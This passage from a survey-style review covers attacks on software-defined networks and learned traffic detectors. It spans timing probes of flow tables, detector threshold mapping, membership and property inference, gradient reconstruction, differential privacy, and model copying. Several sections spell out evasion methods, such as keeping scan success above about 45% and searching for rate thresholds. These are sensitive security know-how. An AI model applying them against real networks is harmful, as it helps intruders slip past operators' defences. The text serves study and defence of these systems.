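Many of the attacks described so far need information that an outsider wouldn't have, such as which rules a switch holds or how busy the network is. An ordinary host can work out some of this by sending packets and timing the replies, which is a form of network-state inference.

### What a delay reveals

A packet that matches a rule gets a faster reply than one that has to wait for the controller. If the rule table is full, the controller has to delete an old rule before it can add the new one, which takes even longer.

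Leng, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *An Inference Attack Model for Flow Table Capacity and Usage*, measured reply times in Mininet, with 20 hosts on one switch and 100 measurements of each case. Replies took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds when a rule in the flow table matched the packet, and 3 to 5 milliseconds when none matched but the table had room. When none matched and the table was full, they took 6 to 8 milliseconds (8 to 10 elsewhere in the paper). The ranges didn't overlap, so one reply was usually enough to tell the cases apart.

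Delays vary more on the internet than in an emulator. *Fingerprinting software-defined networks*, by Bifulco, Cui and colleagues, measured the same signal with hardware switches, from hosts around the world.

### A table with 1,000 entries

Suppose a flow table can hold 1,000 rules and other users' traffic already uses 700 of those places. When the table is full, the controller deletes the oldest rule to make room for a new one. No rule expires, and nobody else starts a new flow during the attack. The attacker knows none of this and sends packets with different made-up addresses, so that each packet needs its own rule.

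| Attacker's rules added so far | Other users' rules left | Free entries | Effect of the attacker's next new packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | The controller adds a rule |
| 300 | 700 | 0 | The controller deletes another user's rule, then adds one |
| 650 | 350 | 0 | The same |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | The controller deletes the attacker's first rule, then adds one |

From the 301st rule on, the controller must delete a rule before adding one, so replies become slower. The attacker concludes that 300 entries were free. To find the table's total capacity, the attacker keeps adding rules and occasionally resends the first packet. The reply to that packet stays fast until the 1,001st rule displaces the first rule. The table therefore holds 1,000 rules, and other users' rules initially filled 700 entries.

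By then, the attacker has deleted all 700 of the other users' rules, so those users' next packets have to wait for the controller. The measurement is therefore itself a small attack, and the other users may notice it.

Other traffic makes the attacker underestimate both the table's capacity and the number of rules other users had in it. Suppose other users add 20 rules before the table fills and 50 afterwards. The table then fills after the attacker has added 280 rules, and the attacker's first rule disappears when the attacker adds the 931st. The attacker concludes that the table can hold 930 rules and that other users had 650.

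Rule expiry also causes errors. If 50 of the other users' rules expire before the table fills, the attacker finds 350 free entries, not 300. The attacker's own rules can expire too. If every rule lasts five seconds and the attacker sends 100 packets a second, the first rule disappears after about 500 packets, and the attacker could wrongly conclude that the table holds 500 entries.

The attacker can avoid this by filling the table before anything expires. Filling 2,000 entries in five seconds takes 400 packets a second, which Leng and colleagues consider easy. The attacker can also measure the timeouts, for example by repeating a packet at longer and longer intervals until the reply is slow. In Leng and colleagues' tests, these estimates were within 10% of the true values.

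Leng and colleagues tested the capacity attack on tables of 100 to 1,000 entries. Estimates were off by at most 10% when the controller deleted the oldest rule first, and by up to 15% when it deleted the least recently used rule. The second case is harder because the attacker has to keep using all of the earlier rules so that the controller deletes other users' rules first. If the attacker resends every earlier packet after each new one, measuring a table of 1,000 entries takes about half a million packets.

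The average estimate for a 400-entry table was 408, even though other traffic can only lower the estimate. This is probably because the attacker keeps sending packets while the controller installs a rule. The researchers installed the other users' rules in advance, so the results don't show how well the method works on a busy network.

### Table size, replacement policy and load

*Flow Table Security in SDN* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) extends their 2020 conference paper with a more robust method. The method only has to distinguish a fast reply from a slow one, so it doesn't depend on the extra delay caused by a full table. It also works when the attacker doesn't know which rule the switch deletes first.

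If a table holds four entries and the attacker sends six new packets, numbered 1 to 6, the table ends up with rules for packets 3 to 6. The attacker then resends the packets in reverse order. Packets 6, 5, 4 and 3 get fast replies and packet 2 gets a slow one, so the attacker can infer that the table holds four entries. Resending them in the original order would not work, because the new rule for packet 1 would push out the rule for packet 3, the new rule for packet 2 would push out the rule for packet 4, and so on, making every reply slow.

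If all the replies are fast, the attacker doubles the number of packets and tries again. Other traffic can only reduce the number of fast replies, so the attacker can repeat the measurement and keep the highest count. In a simulation of a 1,000-entry table, the error was 0.2% after the attacker sent about 4,000 packets in four seconds. The attacker was sending 100 times as many packets as everyone else combined, which is realistic only when there is little other traffic.

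Yu and colleagues also tested a 2018 version of the approach Leng had worked on, after changing its stopping condition. On recorded data-centre traffic, its error was about 500% when the switch deleted the oldest flow rule first.

Once the attacker knows the table's size, another short test reveals the replacement policy. If the table holds four entries, the attacker sends packets 1 to 4, then 1 again, then a new packet 5, and finally 2. If the switch deletes the oldest rule, packet 5 has replaced 1, so packet 2 gets a fast reply. If it deletes the least recently used rule, packet 5 has replaced 2, and the reply is slow.

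Other traffic can push out packet 2's rule during the test and make an oldest-first table look like the other kind. Repeating the test helps, because one fast reply is enough to settle the question. If other packets arrive at random at rate *λ*, one test takes time *T*, and the attacker runs *N* tests, the chance of a wrong answer is:

(1 − *e*^(−*λT*))^*N*

Suppose the table has 1,000 entries, the attacker sends 10,000 packets a second and other users send 10. One test takes about a tenth of a second, so *λT* is about 1 and a single test fails 63% of the time. Ten tests take one second, and all ten fail only 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues report over 95% accuracy in simulation with these rates.

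The attacker can also estimate how much traffic other users send. A compromised switch can do this from its own counters, but an ordinary host has to use the share of its probes that get fast replies. Suppose it sends the same kind of packet at random, *r* times a second on average, to a switch that deletes the oldest rule first. If a share *h* of replies are fast and a new rule takes *d* seconds to install, a rule survives for about:

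*τ* = *h*(1 + *rd*) / [*r*(1 − *h*)]

If an attacker sends one packet a second, a rule takes 0.02 seconds to install, and 80% of replies are fast, then rules survive for about four seconds. If only 50% of replies are fast, rules survive for about one second, so other users are filling the table roughly four times as fast. The attacker can repeat this at several sending rates to estimate the total traffic, the number of flows, and how unevenly the traffic is spread over them. These estimates were within about 10% of the true values for both simulated and recorded traffic. But each experiment lasted about 1,000 seconds and the attacker needs several, so the method measures average load and would miss a short peak.

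Knowing which rule a flow table deletes first helps an attacker plan. To reduce the share of legitimate packets that find a matching rule to 67%, the attacker needed nearly three times as much traffic per flow when the table deleted the oldest rule as when it deleted the least recently used one. The second policy is usually considered better, but it made this attack easier because the attacker's busy flows kept their rules.

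The team repeated the main experiments in Mininet with similar results. They set the timeouts to 65,535 seconds, or about 18 hours, so expiry did not affect the results. Their attack also assumes the target is the edge switch that the attacker's machine connects to. They leave open how well it would work on switches deeper in the network.

### Who has talked to whom

An attacker can detect another user's traffic by detecting a rule that the traffic created. Liu, Reiter and Sekar (2017), in *Flow Reconnaissance via Timing Attacks on SDN Switches*, use this to find out whether two machines have recently been in contact. The attacker forges a packet from machine A to server B. If the reply is fast, a matching rule was already installed, so A probably contacted B within the last timeout period.

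Probing could reveal whether an intrusion detector has flagged an attack. Some detectors send a record to a logging server whenever they flag something. An attacker who does something suspicious and then probes for a rule between the detector and the logging server may learn whether the detector raised an alarm. This would also work on a learned detector, without access to its scores or labels.

Rules that cover several flows make a probe's result ambiguous. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether flow 1 occurred. A high-priority rule covers flows 1 and 2, and another rule covers flows 1 and 3. If the attacker probes with flow 1, a fast reply could come from either rule, so any of the three flows could be the cause. Probing with flow 2 is better, because flow 3 could not have caused a fast reply. Liu and colleagues built a probabilistic model of the flow table to choose the best probe.

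In Mininet, the model improved accuracy by only about 2% on average in the cases where inference was possible. In some kinds of network, however, it raised average accuracy from about 62% to nearly 85%. These experiments assumed a well-informed attacker who already knew the set of possible rules and roughly how often each flow occurred.

An attacker can also time the controller, even with probes that get no reply. They send the probes together with ordinary packets that need new rules. If the probes also need the controller, the extra work delays the replies to the ordinary packets. Sonchack, Dubey and colleagues (2016) used this kind of attack on physical switches and controllers in *Timing-based Reconnaissance and Defense in Software-defined Networks*, and report over 99% accuracy in learning which hosts communicated, what the access rules were and how the operator monitored the network.

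### Reconstructing rules and security settings

Some tools try to recover the rules themselves. *Adversarial Network Forensics in Software Defined Networking* (Achleitner, La Porta and colleagues, 2017) presents SDNMap, a scanner that sends probes and listens to the network's traffic to work out which packets each rule matches and what it does with them. The paper reports over 96% accuracy for rules between pairs of endpoints.

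On the Floodlight controller, SDNMap found a rule that dropped packets between two specific addresses. An attacker who knows this rule can forge a different source address, and the controller will handle the packet in its default way. In another example on the same controller, an attacker can see which server a load balancer chose. The balancer gives clients one public address and then rewrites it to the address of a particular server. Some error messages contain a copy of the packet that caused them, including the rewritten address.

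*Inferring OpenFlow Rules by Active Probing in Software-Defined Networks* (2017) presents INSPIRE, a method that infers rules from packet delays. INSPIRE sends packets with various header values, groups them by delay, and looks for the values that each group has in common. Its accuracy reached 98.41% in simulation.

In *Know Your Enemy*, Conti, De Gaspari and Mancini (2016) assume the attacker can already read one switch's flow table, perhaps through a debugging port or unencrypted messages from the controller. The attacker does something suspicious and checks which rule the controller installs in response. This can reveal the network's security policy as well as its rules.

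They tested this in Mininet with one switch and 100 web servers. The controller ran TRW-CB, a common algorithm for detecting scans, in which a machine tries many addresses to see which ones respond. The attacker learned how it worked in stages:

1. After ten failed connections, the controller installed a rule that dropped everything from the attacker's address. The network therefore detects scans and blocks the source.
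2. The controller detected scans at any speed, so speed wasn't the criterion.
3. The attacker sent 100 requests to servers that always answer. The first 10 succeeded, the next 39 failed, and the following 20 succeeded. This suggested that each address starts with 10 credits and earns two more for each successful connection.
4. The attacker varied the share of connections that failed. The controller never detected scans in which more than about 45% of connections succeeded.

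The attacker then mapped which of seven subnetworks could reach which others, and avoided detection by adding enough successful connections to stay above that level. The map matched the controller's settings exactly.

Conti and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the operator sees what looks like an ordinary scan and doesn't realise that someone is studying the detector. But the attacker has to set off the detector repeatedly to find its threshold, and an attentive operator would notice that even without understanding why. The researchers suggest the same approach could reveal which traffic features a learned detector uses, but they didn't test it on one.

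### What a learned function would add

Leng, Yu, Liu, Achleitner, Conti and their colleagues studied ordinary control logic, where attackers learned about flow tables, access lists and a fixed detection algorithm. If a learned model makes the decisions, its responses may reveal more, because they can depend on measurements of many users' traffic.

*Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings* (Wang, Mittal and Rexford, 2021) examines programmable switches, which can run functions such as caching or attack filtering themselves. It describes a hypothetical switch with a fixed rule that reroutes any user who sends a lot of traffic. An attacker could learn how much a user has sent by forging packets from the user's address and counting how many it takes before the delay changes. If the switch reroutes after 1,000 packets and the attacker needed to send only 400, the user must have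 sent the other 600.

Wang and colleagues also discuss NetCache, which keeps popular items on the switch. A fast response shows that an item is in the cache, so an attacker can learn what other people are requesting. Wang and colleagues argue that both attacks are possible but don't measure them, and neither attack involves a learned model.

Suppose a control agent chooses between a path with a 10-millisecond round trip and one that takes 18. An attacker sends a small, steady flow and watches for the delay to jump, which would suggest that the agent has moved the flow to the slower path. At night, the attacker has to add 20 megabits a second before the agent moves the flow, but at noon 5 are enough. Other users might therefore be sending 15 megabits a second more at noon.

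That conclusion would be sound if routing depended only on a fixed threshold for total load. A learned agent's choice might also depend on the time of day, the number of flows or the state of a distant link, and the agent might sometimes try the other path to explore. After retraining, it might respond differently to the same load. The attacker would first have to work out the model's decision rule, or at least measure its behaviour when the other users' load was known.

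A learned model can also leak information through its mistakes. Park, the learned load balancer that Hè and colleagues studied, sent most small jobs to slow servers if a few large jobs had arrived just before. A customer with small jobs could notice the slowdown and guess that someone else had submitted large ones, though the slowdown could have other causes. Hè and colleagues didn't study this as a privacy problem.

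Automatic blocking could also leak information about other users. Some detectors use features computed from everyone's traffic, such as how widely source addresses vary. If the same test traffic gets through in the morning but is blocked in the afternoon, other users' traffic may have changed. The different result could also come from the attacker's own test traffic, which affects those features, or from a new model the operator loaded in between.

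### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to hide the difference in delay. By Leng and colleagues' figures, a switch would have to hold each matched packet for about 4 milliseconds to make it look like one that needed a new rule. Delaying every packet this way would make a 0.25-millisecond reply about 16 times slower. *Fingerprinting Software-defined Networks* (Cui, Karame and colleagues, 2015), a longer paper by Bifulco's team, proposed delaying only the first few packets of each flow, according to Liu and colleagues. This barely slows long connections, but it may delay every packet of a short one.

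Sonchack and colleagues tested a different defence, a timeout proxy, which sends a switch a default response if the controller takes too long to answer. An attacker can then learn less from the delay about how busy the controller is. The proxy reduced the attack's accuracy from over 99% to below 50%, and the researchers say operators can configure it to have minimal impact on other traffic. It probably wouldn't stop Yu and colleagues' attack by itself, because a packet that needs any response, even a default one, would still take longer than one that matches a rule.

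The proxy could also cause problems for a slow learned detector. If the default response is to forward the packet, some attacks will get through before the detector finishes. If the default is to drop it, legitimate users will lose packets whenever the controller is busy.

An operator can remove the signal by installing every rule in advance, but this takes a lot of table space. If 200 hosts can all contact each other, a separate rule for each sender and receiver pair requires 200 × 199 = 39,800 rules, while Leng and colleagues say typical tables hold 750 to 3,000 entries. Broader rules take less space and make it harder for an attacker to tell which flow occurred. However, a switch counts packets per rule, so broader rules also give the detector less detailed features.

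Changing how the switch deletes rules offers only partial protection. Leng and colleagues recommend letting the switch choose which rule to delete, an option in newer versions of OpenFlow. This could hide when the table becomes full, but the attacker's first rule would still disappear eventually. Deleting rules at random would disrupt the tests that depend on deletion order, but it probably wouldn't protect the load estimates, because Yu and colleagues' approximation also covers random deletion.

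Conti and colleagues propose flow obfuscation against attackers who can read flow tables. The first switches on a path rewrite the packet's addresses, and only the *k*-th switch applies the real decision. An attacker has to watch all *k* switches to connect a packet with the rule it caused. If the attacker can watch *n* switches and there are *o* possible next switches at each step, the paper gives the chance of watching the right ones as:

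[(*n*/*k*)/*o*]^(*k*−1)

With four watched switches and four choices at each step, this chance is 50% for *k* = 2 and 1.6% for *k* = 4. But the formula divides the watched switches evenly between the steps, and the attacker already knows the first switch. So with *k* = 2, the attacker can watch the first switch and three of the four possible second switches, which raises the chance to 75%.

The researchers analyse this defence but don't measure how well it protects the network or how much overhead it adds. Traffic that the first switch would have dropped now travels *k* steps, and the controller must track every rewritten address. The method probably also needs more table space, because flows with individually rewritten addresses can't easily share one broad rule.

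Operators can also try to detect the probing. An attacker who fills a table in seconds causes an easily noticed burst of packet-ins from one host. The slower load measurements are harder to catch. In Yu and colleagues' tests on recorded traffic, probe flows sent from one packet every 20 seconds to about 1.4 packets a second, and an attacker could spread them over several hosts. The controller also receives packet-ins only for probes that need a new rule, not for those that get a fast reply.

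## What does a trained detector reveal about its training traffic?

A trained detector's output can reveal something about the traffic it was trained on, which the operator recorded weeks or months earlier, whereas probing a switch reveals what the network is doing now. The best-known attack of this kind is membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested this attack on commercial prediction services.

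The attack uses a classifier's confidence, the score it attaches to its label. Training reduces the error on the training records, so a model is often more confident about those than about similar records it wasn't trained on. Suppose a detector labels two very similar flows benign, the first with a confidence of 0.999 and the second with 0.95. An attacker who sets the cut-off at 0.99 would conclude that only the first was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues trained another model to recognise such differences instead of picking a cut-off by hand.

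Most of the difference comes from overfitting, where a model learns details of its training records that don't carry over to other data. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), the attack became more accurate the longer the model trained. Repetitive traffic makes the attack harder because a detector may give a score of 0.999 to every routine name lookup, whether or not that lookup was in the training set.

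Network records can be sensitive. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* (2021) notes that traffic from household devices can reveal their owners' daily habits, and *Intrusion Detection based on Federated Learning* (2023) gives the example of health information in a medical network's traffic. But an attacker must already have a record to test whether it was in the training data, so the result is useful only if membership reveals something the record doesn't. For example, if a detector's training data came from a single clinic, membership would show that someone had made that connection at the clinic.

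Membership inference could also help with poisoning, because a reliable test would show attackers whether the operator had trained on the traffic they sent.

### With and without confidence scores

An ordinary host sees only whether its packets arrive. Its simplest test is to guess that a record was in the training set whenever the detector labels it correctly. If the detector correctly labels 99.9% of its training records and 99.5% of other records, the test flags those same percentages of each group, which is hardly better than flagging everything.

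Better tests exist that don't need confidence scores. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes one that worked on text models with very few queries. Against a detector, an attacker might change a flow gradually and measure how much change flips the decision, since a model's decision may survive larger changes near a record it trained on. That takes many attempts, and a host can't set the features exactly because some of them depend on other people's traffic. Each attempt also sends new traffic that the operator might record, so the test could add its own records to the next training set.

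A controller application that can read the detector's output can see its scores. Every site in a federated system can also get them, because each one receives the whole model. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) uses the term "insider membership inference" for an attack in which one participant tests records against a model that the others helped to train.

### The 48.4% figure

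Membership inference leaves the detector unchanged, so it can't reduce the detector's accuracy. Yasarathna and Le-Khac nevertheless attribute their largest drop in detection accuracy, 48.4%, to this attack.

The figure comes from subtracting two unrelated scores. On InSDN, the detector labelled 99.52% of records correctly and the membership attack scored 51.12%, a difference of 48.40 points. If the membership attack were perfect and scored 100%, the same subtraction would show detection accuracy rising by about half a point.

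The published table suggests that the 51.12% accuracy on InSDN came from a test containing only training members. Recall is also 51.12%, and precision (the share of flagged records that really were members) is 99.99%. Without non-members there can be no false positives, so precision is practically 100%, and accuracy equals recall, the share of members that the attack recognised. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same recall and precision would have given an accuracy of about 75.6%. The CICIDS2017 results follow the same pattern, with accuracy and recall both at 93.70%.

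On CICIoT2023, recall is 99.99%, while accuracy and precision are both 73.59%. An attack that called every record a member would get these scores if 73.59% of the test records were members. Yasarathna and Le-Khac may instead have swapped precision and recall, which would make this dataset match the other two. They used 70% of each dataset for training, so calling every record a member would score 70% on the full dataset rather than 73.59%, which slightly favours a swap. Under either explanation, the results don't show that the attack could tell members from non-members.

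This is an inference from the table, because the paper doesn't describe the mix of members and non-members in the test. If it's right, the study's ranking of the datasets is reversed. It calls InSDN the most affected, but the attack recognised the smallest share of members there. The study also says its membership attacker knows the training data, but such an attacker would have no need to infer membership.

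### Counting false positives

Even a correct recall of 51% wouldn't show how well the attack works. Suppose an attacker tests 100 members and 100 non-members, and flags 51 of the members:

| Non-members flagged by mistake | Accuracy | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 84% |
| 1 | 75% | 98% |

An attacker who also flags 51 non-members does no better than guessing at random. If the attacker flags only one non-member, almost every flagged record was in the training data, which is a serious privacy problem.

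False positives matter even more when members are rare. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 flows were in the training set. An attack that finds 51 of them with a 10% false-positive rate also flags 990 of the other 9,900, so about 95% of the flows it flags were not in the training set.

Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Average accuracy can make an attack look much more effective. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022), an attack on an image classifier was 71% to 73% accurate, but it found only 1.8% to 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Yasarathna and Le-Khac give no comparable figure for their traffic detectors, so their results can't show whether the leak is serious or nonexistent.

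### Properties of the whole training set

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn facts about the training set as a whole. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) attacked a classifier that separated web traffic from name lookups. They wanted to learn whether the web traffic in its training set had gone to Google's search engine. The classifier's features included no addresses.

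Researchers trained 70 support vector machines on records from a real internet provider. Half were trained on data in which all the web traffic went to Google, and the other half on data in which none did. Each model stores its support vectors, the training records nearest its dividing surface, and the researchers trained a decision tree to identify a model's group from these records. They report a precision of 95% and a recall of 93% for the Google group.

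The tree was scored on more than 5,000 individual support vectors, not on 70 classifiers. Vectors from one classifier could therefore appear in both the training and the test data, so the tree may partly have recognised classifiers it had already seen. The two groups were also as different as possible. An operator's real training set would mix some Google traffic with other traffic, and the Google share would be harder to estimate.

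The attacker needs the complete model, which someone might extract from a vendor's product. The model contains its support vectors, which are actual training records.

### Rebuilding records from shared updates

Federated learning keeps traffic records at each site, but the updates that sites send can contain enough information to reconstruct the records. Suppose a site trains on one record, and each neuron in the first layer of its neural network has a bias and a weight for each feature. The gradient of each weight then equals the gradient of the neuron's bias multiplied by the feature's value. For a record with two features, if the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.35, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the feature values, 0.2 and 0.7. If the batch contains several records, their gradients are added together, and the division gives only a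 weighted combination of their features.

An attacker can also start with a made-up record and adjust it until its gradient matches the one the site sent. *FedDef* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods on detectors trained by ten sites, with a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. Early in training, the server recovered single records almost exactly and got every label right. In one example, the protocol and service matched the original, but the byte count was slightly off.

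Gradients become smaller later in training, and the matching method works much less well. Its label accuracy fell to 52% and 53% on the two datasets with two classes, which is close to chance. The division method remained accurate, but it works only on batches of one. Chen and colleagues trained their detectors on batches of 1,000 records but tested reconstruction on batches of 1, 5 and 10, so the results don't show how much a server could recover from the training they ran.

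The server could use the recovered records to evade detection. The researchers trained a generator on 100 reconstructed benign records, and its output evaded Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector, on most of the datasets. Their own defence replaces each site's records with invented ones that produce nearly the same gradients. In its most accurate setting, it lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points. The defence hid the labels well on the datasets with many attack types, but early in training the server still recovered 92% and 97% of the labels on the two-class datasets.

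The danger may be smaller for other models. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that gradient matching is unlikely to rebuild images in modern, well-tuned systems, even from a single image. But this result may not apply to Chen and colleagues' detector, because it was a simple three-layer network and a traffic record has far fewer values than an image (41 to 100 features in their tests).

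### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. The operator adds randomness to training, so the same data can produce different models. The guarantee compares two training sets that differ in one record. For any group of possible models, the chance that training on one set produces a model in that group must be at most *e*^*ε* times the chance with the other set, plus a small allowance *δ*. The number *ε* is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection.

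A membership attack answers "member" for some group of models. Its true-positive rate is the chance of that answer when the record was in the training set, and its false-positive rate is the chance when it wasn't. The definition therefore gives a limit for every possible attack:

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^*ε* × false-positive rate + *δ*

With *ε* = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members, plus *δ*. With *ε* = 3, the limit is about 20%. With *ε* = 10, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so the guarantee does not limit the attacker at that false-positive rate.

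The guarantee usually covers one record, but a host may produce thousands of flows. When *δ* is zero, protecting five flows together multiplies *ε* by five, and a limit of 2.7% becomes no limit. An operator who wants to hide whether a customer was in the data has to count all of that customer's flows as one record, which requires more noise.

The standard method for differentially private training is DP-SGD. At each step, it computes the gradient for each record separately, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise to the sum. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare attacks, because it has few records to learn them from.

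*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ten sites and UNSW-NB15, a public dataset with nine types of attack. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.954 without privacy noise to 0.738 at *ε* = 1. It detected 52.5% of the records for Shellcode, one of the rare attacks, and 20% of those for Worms, which was one record out of only five. The server combined updates by taking the median, which can also suppress a rare attack's signal, so differential privacy isn't the only possible cause of the fall.

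Poor tuning can make privacy seem to harm a detector's performance much more than it has to. At *ε* = 1, Tory and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.007 with the usual learning rate and 0.738 with a rate lowered to suit the noise.

Chen and colleagues measured smaller accuracy losses with added noise. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 98.5% on KDD99, from 98.2% to 97.1% on CIC-IDS2017 and from 74.6% to 70.5% on UNSW-NB15. They set the size of the noise directly rather than aiming for a particular *ε*, so these losses don't correspond to a known limit on membership inference. Early in training, the server could recover at least 99% of the labels despite the noise.

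Attacks in practice often fall well short of the limit. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), which didn't use traffic data, an attack on models trained with *ε* = 4 found 0.36% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the limit from the formula is about 5.5%. The models lost an average of 23.84% in accuracy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) used much less noise on an image task, with *ε* in the thousands, and still got better protection than five defences without formal guarantees. An operator might also use that little noise, but would have to test the detector against strong attacks, because the formula gives no useful limit when *ε* is so large.

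Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole training set. Ateniese and colleagues repeated their Google experiment with a program that groups similar flows, with and without differential privacy. Even with it, the centres of the groups differed visibly depending on whether the training data included Google traffic. They show this only in plots, without an error rate, but the result makes sense because a model that revealed no overall patterns in its training traffic couldn't classify traffic.

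## Can an attacker copy the model by watching what the network does?

To copy a model, an attacker collects inputs along with the model's answers to them, then trains a second model to give the same answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, describe model stealing as using the target to label the attacker's own data. The training works as it does for an ordinary detector, except that the target's answer *f*(*xᵢ*) replaces the true label:

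minimise (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*g*(*xᵢ*; *φ*), *f*(*xᵢ*))

Here *g* is the copy, *φ* its parameters, and *N* the number of answers the attacker has collected. The attacker needs neither the true labels nor the operator's training data.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be a good detector without being faithful to the original. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. For example, an original detector and two copies might label the same 100 flows as benign or malicious:

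| Model | Correct labels | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 100 |
| Copy A | 97 | 94 |
| Copy B | 93 | 98 |

Suppose the original detector makes five mistakes. Copy A corrects four of them but makes two new ones, while Copy B repeats all five and adds two. Copy A is better for an attacker who just wants a free detector, but Copy B is better for practising evasion because it misses the same malicious flows as the original. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats fidelity as reproducing the original's answers even when they are wrong. A faithful copy also helps with poisoning, since the attacker can use it to test which false records would do the most harm.

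The fidelity score depends on the test inputs. If a detector flags 1% of ordinary traffic, a model that labels everything benign agrees with it 99% of the time. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends that researchers who claim to have recovered a model's function plot fidelity against the number of queries and also test on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. But evenly drawn traffic features would often describe flows that can't exist, so real flows near the detector's decision boundary would probably be a better test for a network.

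### What counts as a query

Commercial online prediction services return a label, and often a score, for each record a customer submits. A network normally gives outsiders no such way to query its model. The attacker has to send a flow and observe whether the controller forwards, drops, reroutes or delays it, and a drop may be unrelated to the detector.

The model can classify two identical test flows differently because some features depend on other users' traffic. If the controller blocks a source address after one positive result, every later flow from that address also fails, regardless of how the model would have classified it.

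Apruzzese and colleagues add that an attacker has to send queries slowly to avoid setting off other alarms, which could take days or weeks. Yet several of the attacks they reviewed assumed unlimited queries, while one used hundreds and another tens. They see one realistic way to get unlimited queries: buying the same commercial detector and testing it in a private laboratory. The attacker would have to find out which product the target uses and recreate the target's network and settings, so this suits only skilled and determined attackers.

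### Finding one threshold

A detector might block any source that sends more than a certain number of packets per second. An attacker who knows only that this threshold is between 0 and 1,024 can find it by binary search. The attacker tests the middle of the range, keeps the half that must contain the threshold, and repeats.

If the threshold is 700 packets a second, the detector lets 512 through, blocks 768, lets 640 through and blocks 704. It then lets 672, 688, 696 and 700 through, and blocks 702 and 701. Each query halves the range, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so after ten queries the attacker knows the threshold to within 1 packet a second.

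This search cost the attacker four blocked queries, and the average over all possible thresholds is five. If each block costs a source address, the attacker may prefer a slower search. Starting at 1 and raising the rate by 1 each time costs only one address, but takes 701 queries for this threshold. Other searches fall between these two:

| Most addresses the attacker can lose | Queries needed in the worst case |
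|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

An attacker who can lose two addresses tests rates of 45, 89, 132 and so on, making each step one smaller than the last, until the first address is blocked. The attacker then returns to the last rate that got through and goes up by 1 until the second address is blocked. If the detector averages traffic over ten seconds, the search takes at most seven and a half minutes, compared with nearly three hours for an attacker who can lose only one address.

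Forging source addresses can make each block less of a setback for the attacker, but replies then go to the forged address, so the attacker needs a second machine at the receiving end to see whether the packets arrive. Forging addresses doesn't help if the controller blocks the switch port instead of the address.

### Many interacting features

A real detector uses many features, and the effect of one often depends on the others. Suppose the detector also allows rates above 700 when packets are large, because video traffic has high rates and large packets. An attacker who tests only small packets will find the threshold of 700 but miss the exception for large ones.

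If the detector compares a weighted sum of 68 features with a cut-off, its boundary is flat, and an attacker can locate it from 68 well-chosen points on the boundary. At ten queries per point, that takes 680 queries and about 340 blocks. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the attacker needs many more points. Trying every combination of ten values per feature would take 10⁶⁸ queries.

In the 2016 experiments that Nguyen cited, copying a small neural network took 54,100 queries, even though the network returned scores. If a detector blocked half of those queries, the attacker would lose about 27,000 addresses. The attacker also can't choose test points freely, because traffic features change together, as they do in Flow-Merge.

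However, an attacker may not need to learn the whole boundary. To hide one botnet, they only have to learn how the detector classifies traffic like that botnet's, which could take far fewer queries.

It is less clear how much the lack of scores protects a network. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), copying from bare labels takes more queries. But in an experiment on medical images in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), copies trained on bare labels did slightly better than copies trained on scores. All the copies were poor, with accuracies of about 35% to 40%, compared with 85.72% for the original. The attacker's query images were very different from the original's training images, which may have mattered more than whether the attacker received labels or scores. An attacker who has only one laptop's traffic for queries could have the same problem.

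### Copying Kitsune without asking it anything

*Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection in IoT Systems* (Qiu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known copy of a network intrusion detector. The copied detector, Kitsune, looks for anomalies in networks of small connected devices, not SDNs. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress a record and then try to reconstruct it. They learn from normal traffic, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

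The attack works like this:

1. The attacker installs a device, such as a switch or router, in the target's network and records traffic.
2. The attacker rebuilds the program that computes Kitsune's 100 features, using its published design.
3. The attacker trains similar autoencoders on the recorded traffic.
4. The attacker uses this copy to find which features affect the error most, then changes malicious packets until the copy's error falls below the alarm threshold.

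Qiu and colleagues call this model extraction, but the attacker trains the copy on similar data and never queries Kitsune. The attack is therefore closer to the surrogate attacks on control agents than to model stealing in the strict sense.

In the experiment, the target trained on 55,000 benign packets and the copy on 5,500, which the paper's introduction describes as 10% of the original training set. A real attacker who arrives after Kitsune has finished training would have to record different traffic, and the copy might be less faithful.

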